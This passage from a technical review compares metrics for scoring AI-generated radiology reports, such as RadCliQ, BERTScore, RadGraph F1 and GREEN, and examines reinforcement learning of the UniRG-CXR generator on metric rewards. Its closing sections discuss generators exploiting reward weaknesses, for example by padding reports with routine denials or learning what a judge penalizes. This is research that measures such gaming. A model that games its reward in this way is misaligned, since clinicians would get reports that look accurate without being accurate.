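| RadCliQ-v1 | 0.479 | 0.295 to 0.630 |
| RadCliQ-v0 | 0.476 | 0.288 to 0.630 |
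| BERTScore | 0.467 | 0.282 to 0.624 |
| FORTE, pooled | 0.432 | 0.247 to 0.586 |
| RaTEScore | 0.402 | 0.212 to 0.572 |
| CheXbert vectors | 0.386 | 0.181 to 0.565 |
| FORTE, degree | 0.383 | 0.208 to 0.536 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.372 | 0.180 to 0.540 |
| BLEU | 0.273 | 0.060 to 0.461 |
| FORTE, impression | 0.235 | 0.016 to 0.445 |
| FORTE, feature | 0.229 | 0.026 to 0.399 |
| FORTE, landmark | 0.135 | -0.068 to 0.310 |
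| CheXbert, positive labels | -0.126 | -0.339 to 0.093 |

FORTE compares radiology terms in four categories. RadCliQ did best among the metrics that do not use a language model as a judge, but the intervals overlap widely. BERTScore, whose score barely changes when a finding is reversed, did about as well as RadCliQ and no worse than RaTEScore or RadGraph F1.

For the CheXbert comparison, the researchers counted uncertain labels as not positive, so a candidate report gets no credit for correctly repeating a hedge. They state no such rule for the other metrics, which presumably handled hedges as usual. The radiologists' form had no option for a finding stated with too much or too little certainty, so these correlations give almost no evidence about how well the metrics handle hedges.

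Because the scores are averaged over the ten reports, the correlations also show which X-rays got good reports, not which of the ten reports was best. A metric can do well on such a test by telling easy X-rays from hard ones. *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar effect in ReXVal. When both candidates were for the same X-ray, BLEU-4 picked the one with fewer errors 45.1% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. This rose to 70.7% when the comparisons also included candidates for different X-rays. All the other reference-based metrics improved too, by at least 7.1 points. Much of the apparent agreement therefore comes from differences between imaging studies, such as report length.

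### Error counts for three generators

Xu and colleagues built a set of 624 generated reports, three for each of 208 studies. The reports came from CheXagent, MAIRA-2 and a baseline model released with the CheXpert Plus dataset. The references come from three collections, and 148 of them are findings sections, which ReXVal lacks. Board-certified radiologists counted errors in ReXVal's six categories and a new one for inarticulate writing. Like ReXVal, the set has no category for negation or hedging.

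The next table gives Kendall's tau between metric scores and the number of clinically significant errors. The signs are reversed, so a positive value means that reports with higher scores tended to have fewer errors.

| Metric | Tau | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.183 | 0.122 to 0.246 |
| SRR-BERT (55 disease labels) | 0.133 | 0.071 to 0.193 |
| RadCliQ | 0.107 | 0.052 to 0.160 |
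| BERTScore with a radiology encoder | 0.076 | 0.017 to 0.131 |
| ROUGE | 0.038 | -0.017 to 0.091 |
| BERTScore | 0.027 | -0.032 to 0.085 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.011 | -0.048 to 0.068 |
| BLEU | -0.034 | -0.086 to 0.020 |
| CheXbert labels | -0.074 | -0.137 to -0.012 |

RadCliQ's tau is 0.107, compared with 0.615 on the 40 ReXVal pairs that Yu and colleagues held out. RadGraph F1 has no detectable relation to the error counts. The table does not include RaTEScore.

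When Xu and colleagues compared only reports on the same study, the three best metrics were GREEN (0.195), BERTScore (0.160) and BLEU (0.153). The results by error type matter more for polarity. GREEN (0.082), RadCliQ (0.052) and BERTScore (0.049) did best on false findings, which include findings that the reference negates, but chance could explain all three figures. For omissions, SRR-BERT reached 0.512 and CheXbert 0.503, so comparing disease labels seems to be a good way to detect missed findings, even though CheXbert's overall result was slightly in the wrong direction.

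Schwartz and colleagues also found RadGraph F1 weak on false findings. Two radiologists checked 100 reports by MAIRA-2 and another generator, LLaVA-Rad, against the images. When RadGraph F1 ranked pairs of reports by false findings, it agreed with one radiologist 42.9% of the time and with the other 57.7%, neither clearly different from guessing. CRIMSON, which uses a language model as judge, agreed with each about 76% of the time. The radiologists' counts agreed poorly with each other, but CRIMSON's result suggests that they were consistent enough for a metric to do much better than RadGraph F1.

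### Can a generator beat an empty report?

Schwartz and colleagues also compared the scores of MAIRA-2's reports on 150 studies with those of an empty report. The table shows how often the empty report scored higher, with ties counted as half a win.

| Metric | Empty report wins |
|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 1.0% |
| RadGraph F1 | 6.7% |
| GREEN | 10.7% |
| CheXbert vectors | 13.3% |
| CheXbert labels | 21.0% |
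| CRIMSON | 54.7% |
| BERTScore | 90.7% |

BERTScore's formula alone does not easily explain its alarming result, because a real report should contain closer matches to the reference than an empty one. The way the software handles empty text may be partly responsible. Schwartz and colleagues did not test RaTEScore or RadCliQ, but RadCliQ could share the problem because it uses BERTScore as an input.

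A low percentage is not strong evidence for a metric either. An empty report has no entities to match, so its RadGraph F1 is zero, and it can tie with MAIRA-2 but never beat it. A figure of 6.7% therefore means that MAIRA-2 also scored zero on about 13% of the studies. On the rest, MAIRA-2 needed only one matching entity to win, which could come from a phrase like "no pneumothorax". CRIMSON ignores normal findings and can give negative scores, so a report can't beat an empty one just by repeating a common negative finding.

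### The same findings in a shorter reference

How much a generator's score gains from common denials depends on how many of them the radiologist wrote down. Some radiologists list every normal structure, and others write one sentence. *Reporting Practice Matters* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such habits affect scores by having a language model, o3, rewrite reference reports in up to 12 ways that kept the clinical meaning. One rewrite condensed the normal findings, another replaced "no pneumothorax, no pleural effusion" with "pleural spaces are clear", and a third replaced hedges with equivalent ones.

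Thirteen radiologists checked 480 pairs of original and rewritten references and found differences that could change treatment in only six. Jeong and colleagues then scored nine generators on four datasets against both versions. To put the metrics on a common scale, they divided each change in average score by the metric's standard deviation over the 36 combinations of generator and dataset. The table gives the interquartile range of these changes, first as an average over the rewrites and then for the rewrite with the largest range.

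| Metric | Average over rewrites | Widest |
|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 0.083 | 0.345 |
| GREEN | 0.245 | 0.739 |
| RaTEScore | 0.384 | 1.443 |
| RadCliQ-v1 | 0.512 | 1.101 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.741 | 1.542 |

A rewrite that lowered every generator's score equally would have a width of zero. A large width means that the change in writing style helps some generators more than others, which can alter their ranking. Under RadCliQ-v1 on MIMIC-CXR, condensing the normal findings moved the generator Libra from first to second place and CheXOne from third to first. Libra was clearly ahead of CheXOne with the original references, but over the 12 rewrites it stayed clearly ahead in two, tied in four and fell clearly behind in six.

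The wording of a normal finding can change a report's score. One rewrite turned "the heart size and mediastinal contours are within normal limits" into "normal cardiomediastinal silhouette". On the ReXGradient dataset, the generator MedVersa uses "cardiomediastinal" in 59.6% of its reports and a smaller version of MedGemma uses it in 0.7%. This type of rewrite improved MedVersa's RadCliQ-v1 score by 0.07 and worsened MedGemma's by 0.13.

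### Credit for routine denials

In an example from Jeong and colleagues, a GREEN score of 0.833 came entirely from normal findings. The radiologist had reported a stable granuloma, a small benign nodule, in the left lung. CheXagent's report missed it but correctly reported no pleural abnormality. When the reference's normal findings were condensed without changing their meaning, the same report scored 0 because GREEN no longer counted those findings as matches. Neither score is a good measure of a report that is right about the pleura but misses the granuloma.

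RadGraph F1 has the same weakness because it counts a denied entity as much as an asserted one. Suppose each finding is one entity and relations don't count. A long reference has two abnormal findings and eight denials, and a short version keeps both abnormal findings but only two denials. The entity F1 would be as follows.

| Candidate | Long reference | Short reference |
|---|---|---|
| All eight denials, neither abnormality | 0.89 | 0.33 |
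| Both abnormalities, no denials | 0.33 | 0.67 |

With the long reference, the candidate that misses every abnormality scores far higher. A generator can get that score while making little use of the image, because most X-rays show no pneumothorax and radiologists often mention its absence. Checking polarity doesn't prevent this, because the candidate's denials match those in the reference.

RaTEScore's weights, which favour agreement on abnormalities, should reduce the problem but may not remove it. If a denial had half the weight of an abnormality, the two abnormal findings in the long reference would have a third of the total weight instead of a fifth, and the eight denials would have the rest. In Jeong and colleagues' test, RaTEScore was less sensitive to style on average than RadGraph F1, but its widest spread was nearly as large, so its scores evidently still depend on how radiologists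 write.

### Training on a mixture of metrics

When a metric is used as a reward, a generator can learn to exploit these weaknesses. The earlier experiments with fact_ENTNLI and RadGraph each combined one factual reward with BERTScore. *Multimodal Large Language Model driven Radiology Report Generation with Clinical Knowledge Enhancement* (2024) instead developed a reward based on RadCliQ, intended to focus the generator on the clinically important parts of a report.

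Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, trained a much larger model, UniRG-CXR, on a mixture. It starts from a general model with eight billion parameters, which first learned to reproduce radiologists' reports from four datasets. In reinforcement learning, the model writes 16 reports for each X-ray, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The first stage uses the reward

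$$r = 0.370\,\text{BERTScore} + 0.253\,\text{CheXbert similarity} + 0.377\,\text{RadGraph F1}$$

Liu and colleagues take the weights from RadCliQ. BLEU is missing from this formula, although they list it elsewhere among the metrics they target.

The second stage adds a term for clinical errors to the reward. CheXprompt uses a GPT model to compare the generated report with the reference and count the errors, $e$. The term is $1/(e+1)$, with a weight of 0.5. Going from one error to none raises the term from 0.5 to 1, while going from five to four raises it only from 0.17 to 0.20, so fixing an error increases the reward more when the report is already nearly correct. A penalty also keeps the model close to its first-stage version, partly to stop it from over-optimizing CheXprompt's error counts.

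The next table compares training methods on MIMIC-CXR alone. Higher is better in every column, because the last one gives the reciprocal of RadCliQ.

| Training | BERTScore | CheXbert similarity | RadGraph F1 | 1/RadCliQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.293 | 0.242 | 0.102 | 0.625 |
| Radiologists' reports | 0.421 | 0.426 | 0.236 | 0.962 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.437 | 0.435 | 0.198 | 0.950 |
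| Both | 0.449 | 0.478 | 0.267 | 1.110 |

Adding reinforcement learning to ordinary training raised RadGraph F1 by 13% and 1/RadCliQ by 15%. Reinforcement learning alone gave a lower RadGraph F1 than ordinary training, which Liu and colleagues attribute to RadGraph's sensitivity to wording.

The reciprocal of RadCliQ can make progress look larger than it is. On a dataset left out of training, UniRG-CXR scored 2.01 on this measure and MedVersa 1.48, a lead of 36%. Its lead was 8% on both BERTScore and CheXbert similarity, and 21% on RadGraph F1. Jeong and colleagues avoid the reciprocal because it becomes unstable when RadCliQ is close to zero.

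UniRG-CXR also scored better than earlier generators on RaTEScore, which was not part of the reward. This is some evidence that it did not merely learn the quirks of the metrics it was trained on. But its base model and training data differed from those of the earlier generators, and RaTEScore also gives credit for matching denials.

In a run without the error-counting term, the number of clinical errors per report fluctuated during training instead of falling steadily, as it did with the full method. Rewarding similarity to the reference was apparently not enough to make the reports more accurate. However, CheXprompt supplied both the error-counting reward and the error counts used to judge the results, so part of the improvement could come from the model learning what CheXprompt penalizes.

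Four radiologists provided independent evidence by comparing UniRG-CXR with three other models on CheXpert Plus. UniRG-CXR averaged 0.292 clinically significant false findings per report, compared with 0.433 to 0.533 for the others, and 0.875 significant omissions, compared with 0.975 to 1.283. The radiologists did not assess the version from before reinforcement learning, so their results support the finished system more than the reward.

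### Stock denials and lost hedges

BERTScore and RadGraph F1 make up about three quarters of the first-stage reward, and both give credit for repeating routine denials. Liu and colleagues do not report whether UniRG-CXR wrote more of these denials after training. In one error they present, the model ended a report with "No pneumothorax", and a radiologist marked this as a clinically significant false finding. One example cannot show that the reward caused the error, but it shows that a routine denial can be harmful.

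Another example suggests that rewards should not discourage statements that a finding is absent altogether. UniRG-CXR wrote only "Small right pleural effusion" and "Right lung opacity", and the radiologist listed "No pneumothorax" and "No focal infiltrate" among the missing findings. A reward that ignored normal findings would not encourage the model to include either.

Liu and colleagues' evaluations don't measure hedging, so we don't know whether the training removed hedges. This is worth checking because Delbrouck and colleagues' smaller model no longer reproduced any hedged finding correctly after training on RadGraph and BERTScore. UniRG-CXR still hedged at least once, in the report with the false denial, which also describes an opacity as "likely atelectasis". Training on RaTEScore would probably discourage hedging less, since it usually scores "possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" alike,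 but it would also do little to teach a generator when a hedge is needed.
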